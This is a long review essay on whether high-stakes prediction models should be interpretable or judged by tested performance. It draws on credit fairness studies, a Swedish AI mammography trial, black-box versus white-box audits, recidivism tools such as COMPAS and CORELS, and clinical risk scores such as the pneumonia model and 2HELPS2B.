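Knowing which variables cause a problem does not always help to fix it. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested tools from seven companies on credit models. Some companies recommended dropping the variables their tools identified as the main drivers of racial disparities, but this made the models considerably less accurate and not significantly fairer. Automated methods that searched many alternative models, or trained a model for accuracy and fairness together, did much better.

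The failure weakens the idea that oversight depends mainly on explanation. It does not count directly against a targeted audit, because the audit keeps the variables in the model and changes how much they matter. *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a later overview of the same project by FinRegLab, a nonprofit that studies financial technology, concludes that the most powerful fairness methods did not necessarily depend on explaining the model first. FinRegLab also found that no explanation tool was best for every regulatory task. The more complex models in the project generally did better on both accuracy and disparity, which supports permitting them, but a regulator could have obtained much of that benefit by requiring lenders to search for fairer alternatives.

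Audits also cost money, which the main theorem ignores. Gillis and colleagues include the cost in their example of the three lending policies. The regulator's expected benefit is 2 whether it does nothing or bans the risky policy. An audit before deployment raises the benefit to 2.75, because the regulator can then forbid the risky policy only when the data suggest a downturn. The audit is worth having only if it costs less than 0.75. The regulator could cut the expected cost by three quarters by auditing only after the risky policy has been followed by a downturn, but some borrowers would already have been harmed.

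None of these audits would help the refused applicant much, because they constrain averages over many people or check selected cases. The lender can still score any one person in a way that nobody outside the company can follow.

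## The case for relying on tested performance

Rudin wants overseers to read the model itself, and Blattner and colleagues want them to read a short description of it. Others would base oversight mainly on results. They think a regulator should compare a model's performance on the people it will affect with that of the best alternative, without insisting on knowing how the model works. The main precedent for this approach is medicine.

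### Treatments that nobody could explain

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made this argument in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for decades without knowing why it works.

Theories about mechanisms have often misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but had to stop early because more of those taking the supplements were developing the disease and dying. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing deserves more trust than a plausible explanation.

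London proposes that regulators approve a model only for specific tasks, much as they approve a drug for specific conditions. Developers would first test the model on data from several settings and then in trials against standard care, and hospitals would keep checking it afterwards. A general preference for interpretable models would harm patients if those models missed more disease. This argument applies only where interpretable models are less accurate, and Rudin disputes that they are for tabular data.

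London also argues that readable models can mislead. One hospital model associated a negative cocaine test with a higher risk of readmission. A doctor who can see this association still does not know what causes it or how to prevent a readmission, but may be tempted to act on it.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), which describes how explanation techniques can fail doctors who are deciding about individual patients. They caution against requiring clinical models to be explainable and instead recommend thorough validation, both internal (on patients from the same source as the training data) and external (on patients from elsewhere). Their criticism is of the available techniques for explaining black boxes, so it does not count against models that are readable from the start.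 In a 2025 review of this debate, Blackman found a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### Whether people meet the same standard

Human decisions can be opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence of this and worry that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. A loan officer can always give a reason for a refusal, but it may be a rationalization after the fact.

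In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill breaks the double standard argument into two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that, if so, it is a mistake to be concerned that it should be more transparent. Hill rejects the argument. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend higher standards for algorithms in some situations.

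The second premise is doubtful even if the first is true, because people and algorithms could both be too opaque. A lender's model also repeats its mistakes for every applicant, whereas a loan officer's odd habits affect only that officer's customers, who may get a different answer at another branch. But testers can run a model on thousands of cases and see exactly what it does, which they cannot do with a loan officer.

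### A trial of breast screening

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the kind of trial that London has in mind. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists would read it and helped them spot possible cancers.

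| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial mainly tested whether AI made interval cancers more than 20% more common. These are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is just below the limit of 1.20, so a large increase is unlikely, but the trial does not establish a decrease.

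The figures also imply that radiologists found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have been found before the next screening. Finding them early could save lives or lead to unnecessary treatment for some women. Unnecessary treatment is less of a worry because sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for those still confined to where they began.

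People can use this evidence without knowing how the AI assesses a mammogram. But the evidence applies to the whole procedure, including the radiologists, so a hospital that replaced both radiologists with the same AI could not rely on that evidence.

### Whether people use transparency well

Rudin expects judges and doctors to make better use of a model they can read, because they can tell what it leaves out. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested a similar idea in four experiments with 3,800 laypeople. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression that used either two or eight input variables. Some saw its coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were almost always the same across these conditions, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers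 presented the model.

People who saw the two-variable model's coefficients were best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow it more closely than people with the eight-variable black box followed theirs, even though most people would have done better on ordinary apartments by accepting the model's predictions. For the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, the two-variable model's prediction was much too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

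A second experiment, with prices typical of the whole United States, gave the same result. In the third, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those with a clear model corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the difference between clear and opaque models nearly disappeared when the screen showed a note that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the coefficients had given people too much to take in. A bank could add such warnings to an opaque model too.

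These participants priced a dozen apartments for a small fee. A professional validator who saw the same coefficients might well notice that the model ignores the balance between bathrooms and bedrooms. The experiments are better evidence about people who use a model case by case than about people who check it in advance.

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies. In one, 168 people who worked in education used models that predicted which Portuguese students would fail. In the other, 168 people who worked in real estate used models that predicted which houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant used one black box and one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression. For each model, they had to predict its output for one case and name its most important input variable.

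Bell and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between people using black boxes and people using readable models on either task. People found the readable models more confusing. Those who saw a decision tree often named the variable at the top as the most important, whether or not it was. However, everyone, including the people with a black box, had been shown how important each variable was overall, which revealed much of the answer to the second task. The study also did not ask anyone to catch a mistake.

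More recent research is mostly about post hoc explanations. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. Among 7,706 participants, people who got explanations with an AI's predictions did 0.09 standard deviations better than people who got predictions alone. In the studies with the least risk of bias, the benefit was 0.05 and not statistically significant. People who got both did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, so most of the benefit seems to come from the predictions. A review of experiments with saliency maps, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), likewise found that people's performance depended strongly on the AI's accuracy and surprisingly little on the explanations.

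One reason may be that people skip the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants did not read all the explanations in detail, contrary to the researchers' assumption.

In some cases, explanations do help people catch an AI's errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They got 48.5% right with an AI's answer alone and 72.5% right when they also had an explanation written by a language model. They recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors with the explanation, compared with 27.5% without it. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument, so the reader can spot a bad explanation. A credit officer who reads that a low external estimate counted against an applicant has no similar way to check whether it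 should have.

Human review is therefore not a dependable safeguard for any kind of model. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports a 2025 experiment in which dermatologists' accuracy rose by 3% when the AI's advice was correct and fell by 7% when it was wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) summarizes an analysis of 74 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two performed better alone. Whether the AI gave explanations did not account for the differences in results between studies. To learn how a doctor and a model perform together, a regulator has to test them together, as the Swedish trial did.

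### What tests can miss

Tests can easily miss rare failures. If a model makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 cases, a test on 1,000 random cases has about a 90% chance of showing no such error (0.9999^1,000). Testers would need about 30,000 cases without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000.

Test results may also not hold when conditions change. All the women in the Swedish trial attended screening in one country in 2021 or 2022, and half were under 54, so the results may not apply to a different population or to a later version of the software. London proposes testing in varied settings and continuing to test, but monitoring reveals a new problem only after it has affected someone.

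A test can also measure the wrong thing. In the housing study by Bell and colleagues, the best black box classified 89% of houses correctly and the best readable model 88%. But the tax assessors could inspect only a quarter of the houses. Of the houses in the best black box's top-ranked quarter, 85% were expensive, compared with 78% for the best readable model. An accuracy test would also have passed a pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk because hospitals had treated them intensively.

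People who contest a decision have a different complaint, because good test results do not show whether the decision about them was based on the right facts. A bank may be able to prove that its model predicts default better than its loan officers did, which is a good reason to use the model. But an error in one refused applicant's credit file would barely change the test results. The comparison with medicine is weaker here, because defendants cannot turn down a risk score the way patients can usually turn down a drug.

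### Audits without access to the model's internals

Auditors have a similar dispute about what they need to see. With black-box access, they can only give a system inputs and observe its outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors should also have white-box access, which lets them examine the weights and activations and retrain the model. They also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the developer's test results. Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) on her blog, mathbabe.

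| Objection by Casper and colleagues | Answer by O'Neil |
|---|---|
| Auditors cannot try every input, so they have to guess which ones matter. | Auditors should use all the records they can get of how the system treated real people. |
| Auditors cannot study the system's components separately. | An audit should find out whether something is going wrong, not where. |
| A system can pass tests for discrimination despite biases in its underlying reasoning. | The reasoning does not matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests. |
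| Explanations made without internal access are often unreliable. | Explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so auditors should test for harm. |
| The results give developers little help in fixing problems. | Fixing problems is a separate job, and combining it with auditing creates a conflict of interest. |

O'Neil's answers are strongest for systems that have already made many similar decisions, such as credit scoring. A new model has no such record, and old records are a poor guide to how people will try to make a general-purpose model misbehave. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a failure, instead of searching by trial and error. Retraining the model on a few examples can also bring out harmful abilities that the developer had only suppressed.

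Casper and colleagues also hope that internal access can provide evidence that a failure will not happen. Their example is a language model that might pander to its users' politics. Black-box auditors can only look for pandering in conversations they collect, while white-box auditors could check whether the model's activations reveal if a user is conservative or liberal. If they do not, the model is unlikely to treat the two groups differently on that basis. However, a capable model would probably register a user's stated politics whether or not it panders, and then the check would not show whether it does.

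*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a middle position. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because such access works for any kind of model and provides direct evidence of how the system behaves. It leaves open when auditors need more access. They seem to need it least for common harms with good records, such as unequal refusal rates, and most for rare or deliberately provoked failures.

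Deeper access increases the risk that a model or trade secrets will leak. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their analyses through an interface that doesn't release the weights. Auditors could also work on the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites, under confidentiality terms like those that bind financial auditors.

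## Accuracy in criminal justice

Courts, prisons and parole boards use risk scores to estimate how likely someone is to commit another crime. Criminologists call this recidivism and usually measure it by whether the person is arrested, charged or convicted again within a fixed period. Several large datasets record these outcomes, so researchers have been able to test Rudin's claim that readable models are as accurate as black boxes on tabular data.

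### COMPAS and the three-rule list

The COMPAS software dates from 1998 and belongs to Northpointe, now called equivant. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, defendants answer 137 questions, including whether their parents ever went to jail. The software gives separate scores from 1 to 10 for general and violent reoffending, where 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that it had scored more than a million people by 2018.

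Rudin's alternative is a list of three rules that predicts arrest from only age, sex and number of prior offences. The CORELS algorithm generated the list using data from Broward County, Florida.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares rule lists with COMPAS on ten test samples from Broward County. On average, the lists predicted correctly for 66.5% of people and COMPAS for 66.0%, when a medium or high COMPAS score counts as a prediction of arrest. Accuracy varied by almost two percentage points between samples, so this difference is too small to be meaningful. The rates of false alarms and missed reoffenders were also similar.

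Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, nearly matched COMPAS with a linear model that used only age and number of prior convictions. They also asked 400 people online to each judge 50 short descriptions of Broward defendants. These people were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that the researchers had probably built and tested the two-variable model on the same data, which would exaggerate its accuracy. The CORELS comparison avoids this problem because its test samples were not used in training.

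However, matching COMPAS is not a demanding test. Experts designed COMPAS from surveys and criminological theory, not with machine learning. CORELS also had the advantage of training on Broward data. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) adds that Northpointe seems to have developed the COMPAS scores for people on parole, whereas Broward used them before trial.

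### Secrecy and typing errors

COMPAS is opaque mainly because it is secret. Its published guide describes the violence score as a weighted sum of current age, age at first arrest, and three subscales covering past violence, past noncompliance, and education and work. Rudin thinks people could follow the model if Northpointe, the company behind it, released the details. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) reports that Northpointe has described the model as a logistic regression. Yet the company withheld the weights when a defendant challenged the tool in *State v. Loomis*.

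Rudin calculates a 73% chance of at least one typing error on a form by assuming 130 entries, each with a 1% error rate. But equivant says that most of the 137 questions assess people's needs, such as treatment, and that the risk model has only six inputs. Several of these inputs are subscales built from many answers, but Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26 of the questions. With 26 entries, the chance of at least one error falls to 23%, and some errors would not change the final score.

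Such errors affect people. *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* mentions Mr Rodríguez, who lost his chance of parole because of an erroneous score. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) found many people in Broward with long criminal records and low COMPAS scores, but could not tell whether the low scores were mistakes. A readable formula makes errors easier to find, but someone still has to check for them. Rudin, Wang and Coker also mention a mistake in a transparent score that led to the release of a man who then committed a murder.

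### Comparisons with machine learning

A better test of Rudin's claim is to compare readable models with the strongest black boxes. *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (Zeng, Ustun and Rudin, 2015) made this comparison using records of 33,796 prisoners released by 15 US states in 1994. The models used 48 yes-or-no input variables to predict six kinds of arrest within three years, and were tested on a third of the prisoners. The readable models were points tables with at most eight entries. The table shows the AUCs.

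| Arrest for | Points tables | Boosted trees | Random forests | CART trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any crime | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Drugs | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| General violence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Domestic violence | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Sexual violence | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Fatal violence | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The points tables came within 0.02 of boosted trees on every outcome except fatal violence. Police arrested only 0.7% of the prisoners for fatal violence, about 80 people in the test data, so those figures are rough, but a parole board might care more about this outcome than any other. Random forests did no better than guessing at predicting fatal violence, so a more complex model is not always more accurate. CART's poor results show that a readable model's accuracy also depends on the algorithm that builds it.

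Wang and colleagues used newer data: 1,954 people from Broward and 250,778 records from Kentucky. They predicted six kinds of reoffending over six months and two years. These are the AUCs for any reoffending within two years:

| Model | Broward | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| Random forest | 0.658 | 0.753 |
| Logistic regression on many variables | 0.670 | 0.745 |
| Additive model with some pairs of variables | 0.664 | 0.751 |
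| Points table | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a public points table that courts use | 0.605 | 0.711 |
| COMPAS | 0.631 | not available |

In Broward, the additive model did slightly better than both kinds of tree ensemble, but the differences are too small to mean much in such a small sample. In Kentucky, boosted trees came first on all 12 prediction problems, leading the best readable model by between 0.004 and 0.015. A lead that consistent in a dataset that large is probably real, although Wang and colleagues conclude that readable models perform just as well. The lead is also small. For any reoffending within two years, boosted trees would correctly rank about eight more of every 1,000 pairs of a reoffender and a non-reoffender than the best readable model would.

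The points table lost much more accuracy. In Kentucky it gives one point for having at least two prior arrests, another for at least three and another for at least five, so its only possible predictions are 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. It gives a 19-year-old and a 60-year-old the same prediction if they have the same number of prior arrests. A longer model with 28 thresholds, which fills a page, reached an AUC of 0.748, 0.011 below boosted trees. A court that insisted on a table short enough to memorize would therefore lose about five times as much accuracy as one that accepted the longer model.

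Accuracy depended more on where the training data came from than on the choice between boosted trees and an additive model. When Wang and colleagues trained models on Kentucky data and tested them on Broward data, the black boxes' AUCs for any reoffending within two years were 0.035 to 0.060 lower than when they were trained in Broward. Models trained in Broward and tested in Kentucky lost 0.046 to 0.120. Some of this loss may reflect different definitions, since the Kentucky data counted only charges that led to a conviction and the Broward data counted all charges.

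Newer studies mostly support this. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied a system that has been in use for over 15 years. They built readable models that predicted better and had smaller differences in error rates between groups. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a systematic review, found that logistic regression and random forests performed about equally well. However, *Machine learning for violence prediction* (2025) reports that black boxes often outperform traditional methods, although their clinical use is still limited. Given this and the result for fatal violence, complex models are most likely to have a useful advantage in predicting violent crime.

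### Algorithms compared with people

The best-known evidence for complex models in criminal justice concerns bail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained boosted trees on New York City cases and simulated letting them decide whom to jail before trial. In the simulations, the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These gains are measured against judges' decisions rather than interpretable models, so they are a strong reason to use an algorithm but do not show that it has to be complex.

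In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment with 645 people and extended it. Under the original conditions, people again predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS (64% against 65%). But those conditions were unusually easy for people, who saw only a few relevant facts and learned after each answer whether they were right. Also, nearly half the defendants had reoffended, so people didn't have to adjust for a rare outcome.

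Lin and colleagues then asked about violent crime, for which police rearrested only 11% of defendants. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, compared with 83% for participants who got feedback and 60% for those who did not. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would also have been right 89% of the time, so accuracy is less informative here than how well each method ranked defendants by risk. In another dataset, participants read descriptions with ten extra facts, including some about work and drug use. The half of offenders they ranked as riskiest included 58% of those who reoffended, compared with 74% for the LSI-R, an existing checklist, and 80% for a logistic regression.

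Judges see more varied information than the original participants did and seldom get quick feedback, so the harder conditions better match their work. But the participants were not judges. The algorithms that outperformed the participants were a checklist, COMPAS and simple regressions, so readable models could provide much of the benefit.

### Why complexity adds so little

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, suggests that machine learning has an advantage only when the data contain nonlinear patterns, and that it helps most with sound, video and text. Criminal records mainly consist of a person's age and counts of past offences. Risk tends to fall with age and rise with the number of offences, and an additive model can capture both curves. The database that Zeng and colleagues used had no employment or family history and recorded drug treatment for fewer than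 14% of prisoners, and no algorithm can make up for that missing information.

Better information can help simple models too. Lin and colleagues' logistic regression ranked people more accurately with the ten extra facts, while the participants barely improved.

The outcomes are also noisy, since people who leave prison with identical records can lead very different lives. Zeng and colleagues suggest that perhaps no model could predict arrests for any crime much better with their data.

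Arrest is also a poor proxy for crime. Police miss many offenders and arrest some innocent people, and they make more arrests where they patrol more heavily. A complex model might therefore gain accuracy by better predicting what the police will do. To reduce this problem, Wang and colleagues counted only charges in Kentucky that led to conviction, and *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* also uses convictions. But a conviction usually starts with an arrest, so this removes only part of the bias.

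### What similar accuracy leaves open

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still treat groups unfairly. According to *Algorithmic fairness*, ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated higher risk, while white defendants who did reoffend were almost twice as likely as Black ones to have been rated low risk. Making a model readable does not remove the disparity, since the CORELS lists have a similar pattern of errors, as does a model that uses only age.

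Part of the difficulty is that definitions of fairness conflict. Suppose 60% of people with a high score reoffend and 20% of people with a low score do, in both of two groups of 100 people. The score is then equally well calibrated for each group. But if more people in group A have high scores, more of its non-reoffenders get them too:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a high score | 60 | 20 |
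| Non-reoffenders with a high score | 24 | 8 |
| Non-reoffenders with a low score | 32 | 64 |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a high score | 43% | 11% |

When groups reoffend at different rates, a score can't generally satisfy both standards. Accuracy cannot settle which one a court should prefer.

Readable models can also differ in fairness. For violent reoffending in Kentucky, Wang and colleagues found that the points table was roughly calibrated across racial groups, while the additive model was not. But the additive model ranked people about equally well in every racial group, with AUCs from 0.766 to 0.775. The points table's AUC was 0.744 for Black defendants and 0.680 for those classed as "other".

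Equally accurate models can also make different predictions about the same person. The CORELS lists were wrong about 33.5% of people and COMPAS about 34.0%. If they never made a mistake about the same person, they would disagree about 67.5% of defendants. The accuracy rates alone don't rule out a figure that high, though the real one is surely much lower. Singh and Castillo treat such disagreement as a problem of arbitrariness.

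### The ProPublica dispute

Rudin criticizes a separate analysis, in which ProPublica used a regression to attribute the scores partly to race, even after accounting for factors such as criminal history and sex. Rudin, Wang and Coker argue that COMPAS may not use race at all.

They tested this by plotting COMPAS scores against age. At each age, the lowest scores should belong to people with no criminal history or other risk factors, so the bottom edge of the plot should show the effect of age alone. That edge was curved, not straight as the company's guide implied. Along it, the score for general reoffending fell by about 0.056 for each year of age up to 33, 0.032 up to 50, and 0.021 after that.

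Rudin and colleagues say that ProPublica's regression did not account for this curve. Age is correlated with race in the data, so a regression that misestimates the effect of age can attribute some of it to race. After subtracting the curve from the scores, they concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race. Northpointe later said that its guide was not a technical document and that it left out transformations of the variables, which fits Rudin and colleagues' account.

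They reconstructed the formula without any of the answers about education, work or drug use, and only the company can confirm it. Some questions, such as how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage, might act as proxies for race even if the model never receives race as an input. The dispute does not affect ProPublica's figures on error rates, which come from counting outcomes and not from the regression. A court that only wanted to know whether race was an input could have found out by reading the formula.

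## Accuracy in clinical risk models

Criminal records are short and noisy, so they contain little that a readable model would miss. Hospital data are richer. They can include tables with thousands of test results and treatments, as well as scans, recordings of brain activity and doctors' notes. Readable models could therefore miss more in hospital data, especially where the data are not in a table.

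### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US research project from the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

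Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A hospital that relied on a rule treating asthma as a sign of lower risk would send these patients home, without the care that had kept them alive.

The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, that asthma was protective. They could have fixed that, for instance by removing the asthma variable and retraining, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive treatment, a network might rate them as low-risk too. The team therefore chose logistic regression. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct this by changing a single weight.

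Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to 14,199 of the project's patients, 11% of whom had died. The model has 46 terms for single input variables and ten for pairs of variables, and each term raises or lowers a risk score. A score of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%, close to the average. Being over 85 adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. Together they raise a score of −2.2 to about −0.85, a 30% risk, if nothing else about the patient changes the score.

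The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. A developer can delete it or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Caruana and colleagues centre every term on zero, so deleting one does not shift the average prediction. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed protective, probably for the same reason as asthma. Researchers on the original project had not noticed either pattern. The heart rate curve showed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because normal rates appeared as zero.

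Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using records of almost 300,000 people. These are the AUCs for both problems:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

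The additive model with pairs did slightly better than boosted trees on pneumonia and equally well on readmission. The table doesn't include neural networks, which beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data in the 1990s. The additive model beat logistic regression by 0.014, so it may have matched the networks or done slightly worse.

Because the misleading pattern is also in the test data, correcting the asthma term would probably lower the AUC a little while making the model safer to use.

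Someone still has to recognize that a curve is wrong. Any doctor knows that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia, but other curves are harder to judge. The predicted risk jumps at ages 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether the jumps reflected retirement, a change in how doctors treat the very old, or chance. The readmission model has 4,456 terms, far too many to check in this way. Doctors can look at the largest contributions for one patient, such as 19 hospital stays in the past year, but they are unlikely to inspect thousands of curves for another mistake like the asthma term.

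### Reviews of models for tabular data

The pneumonia study used two datasets, while *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covered 71 clinical studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared logistic regression with machine learning. Across the 282 usable comparisons of AUCs in these studies, machine learning did better on average.

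Christodoulou and colleagues then checked each comparison for five sources of bias, such as giving the two methods different input variables. The most common was a faulty or unclear test procedure, for example using the test data to choose variables. In the 137 comparisons at high risk of bias, machine learning had a clear advantage. If logistic regression had an AUC of 0.80, the average difference would put machine learning at about 0.85. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, the average difference was zero, but the confidence interval is fairly wide. In the same example, it corresponds to a machine learning AUC between 0.77 and 0.83.

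Christodoulou and colleagues counted single decision trees as machine learning, though people can often read them, so their review does not quite compare readable models with black boxes. More studies used these trees than any other machine learning method, and the trees did worse than the other methods, so the opaque methods alone probably did slightly better than the machine learning average. The studies were also small, with a median of 1,250 patients and 19 input variables, and 79% of them did not address calibration.

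Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, add that the review did not examine why the results varied. They are particularly concerned about small samples, because two models trained the same way on different samples of patients can give the same person very different risks, even if their AUCs are similar. Readable models have this problem too. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which 73% of clinical models based on logistic regression had too few patients. But random forests may need more than 20 times as many cases per input variable as logistic regression to give stable results.

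Later reviews of particular diseases mostly agree with Christodoulou and colleagues. *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology* cites a review in which machine learning improved predictions of five-year breast cancer survival only negligibly. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reviews models that predict which stroke patients will not recover even if doctors reopen the blocked artery. Regression models had a mean AUC of 0.83 and machine learning models 0.81, but the machine learning models ranged from 0.65 to 0.98. These averages come from different groups of patients, and some studies that tried both methods on the same patients found a small advantage for machine learning.

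Recent single studies differ on whether boosted trees predict better than logistic regression. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Sepsis Outcome Prediction* (2026), the two performed similarly on Romanian hospital records, and neither was consistently ahead. In *A Domain-Structured Ensemble Framework for Perioperative Outcome Prediction* (2026), boosted trees predicted surgical outcomes with an AUC of 0.849, while logistic regression and random forests had AUCs between 0.809 and 0.821. A gap of about 0.03 could matter to a hospital. However, boosted trees had a similar lead over logistic regression in the readmission data, and the additive model closed that gap.

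Additive models can also do better than boosted trees when data are scarce. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) cites a benchmark on a small heart disease dataset in which a newer version of Caruana's method had an AUC of 0.898, compared with 0.895 for logistic regression and 0.851 for boosted trees.

### A points table for seizures

Critically ill patients can have seizures that are visible only on an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Continuous monitoring is expensive, so hospitals need to decide who should have it and for how long. The 2HELPS2B score helps them decide with a table of six findings. Its developers used RiskSLIM, an algorithm that Rudin helped design, to produce the score from 5,427 recordings.

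| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic discharges that may be part of a seizure | 2 |
| Repeating discharges or slow rhythmic waves on one side of the brain, or separate repeating discharges on both sides | 1 |
| Extra fast, rhythmic or sharp activity on top of such a pattern | 1 |
| A repeating pattern faster than twice a second | 1 |
| Isolated epileptic discharges | 1 |
| A previous seizure, known or suspected | 1 |

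Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, tested it on 2,111 new patients at six medical centres. The AUC was 0.804, close to the 0.819 in the original data. They also compared the predicted risk of a seizure with the share of patients who had one:

| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | under 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
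| Patients who had a seizure | 4% | 15% | 34% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

The average calibration error was 4.0%, within the 5% limit that Struck and colleagues had set for clinical use. But the score underestimated risk for every group with at least one point, and by seven percentage points for patients with two points.

Doctors can calculate the score after one hour of recording. Among patients who had no seizure in that hour and scored zero, about 3% had one within 72 hours, so Struck and colleagues consider one hour of monitoring enough for these patients. They recommend 12 hours for patients with one point and at least 24 for those with more. *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* reports that other studies have validated the score in critically ill patients.

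Struck and colleagues did not compare the score with a black box, so a more complex model might predict seizures better. A specialist still has to read the EEG and write a report, and the score only adds up the findings. To automate the whole process, a hospital would need a model that recognizes these patterns in the raw signal, and such a model is much harder to make interpretable than a sum of six numbers.

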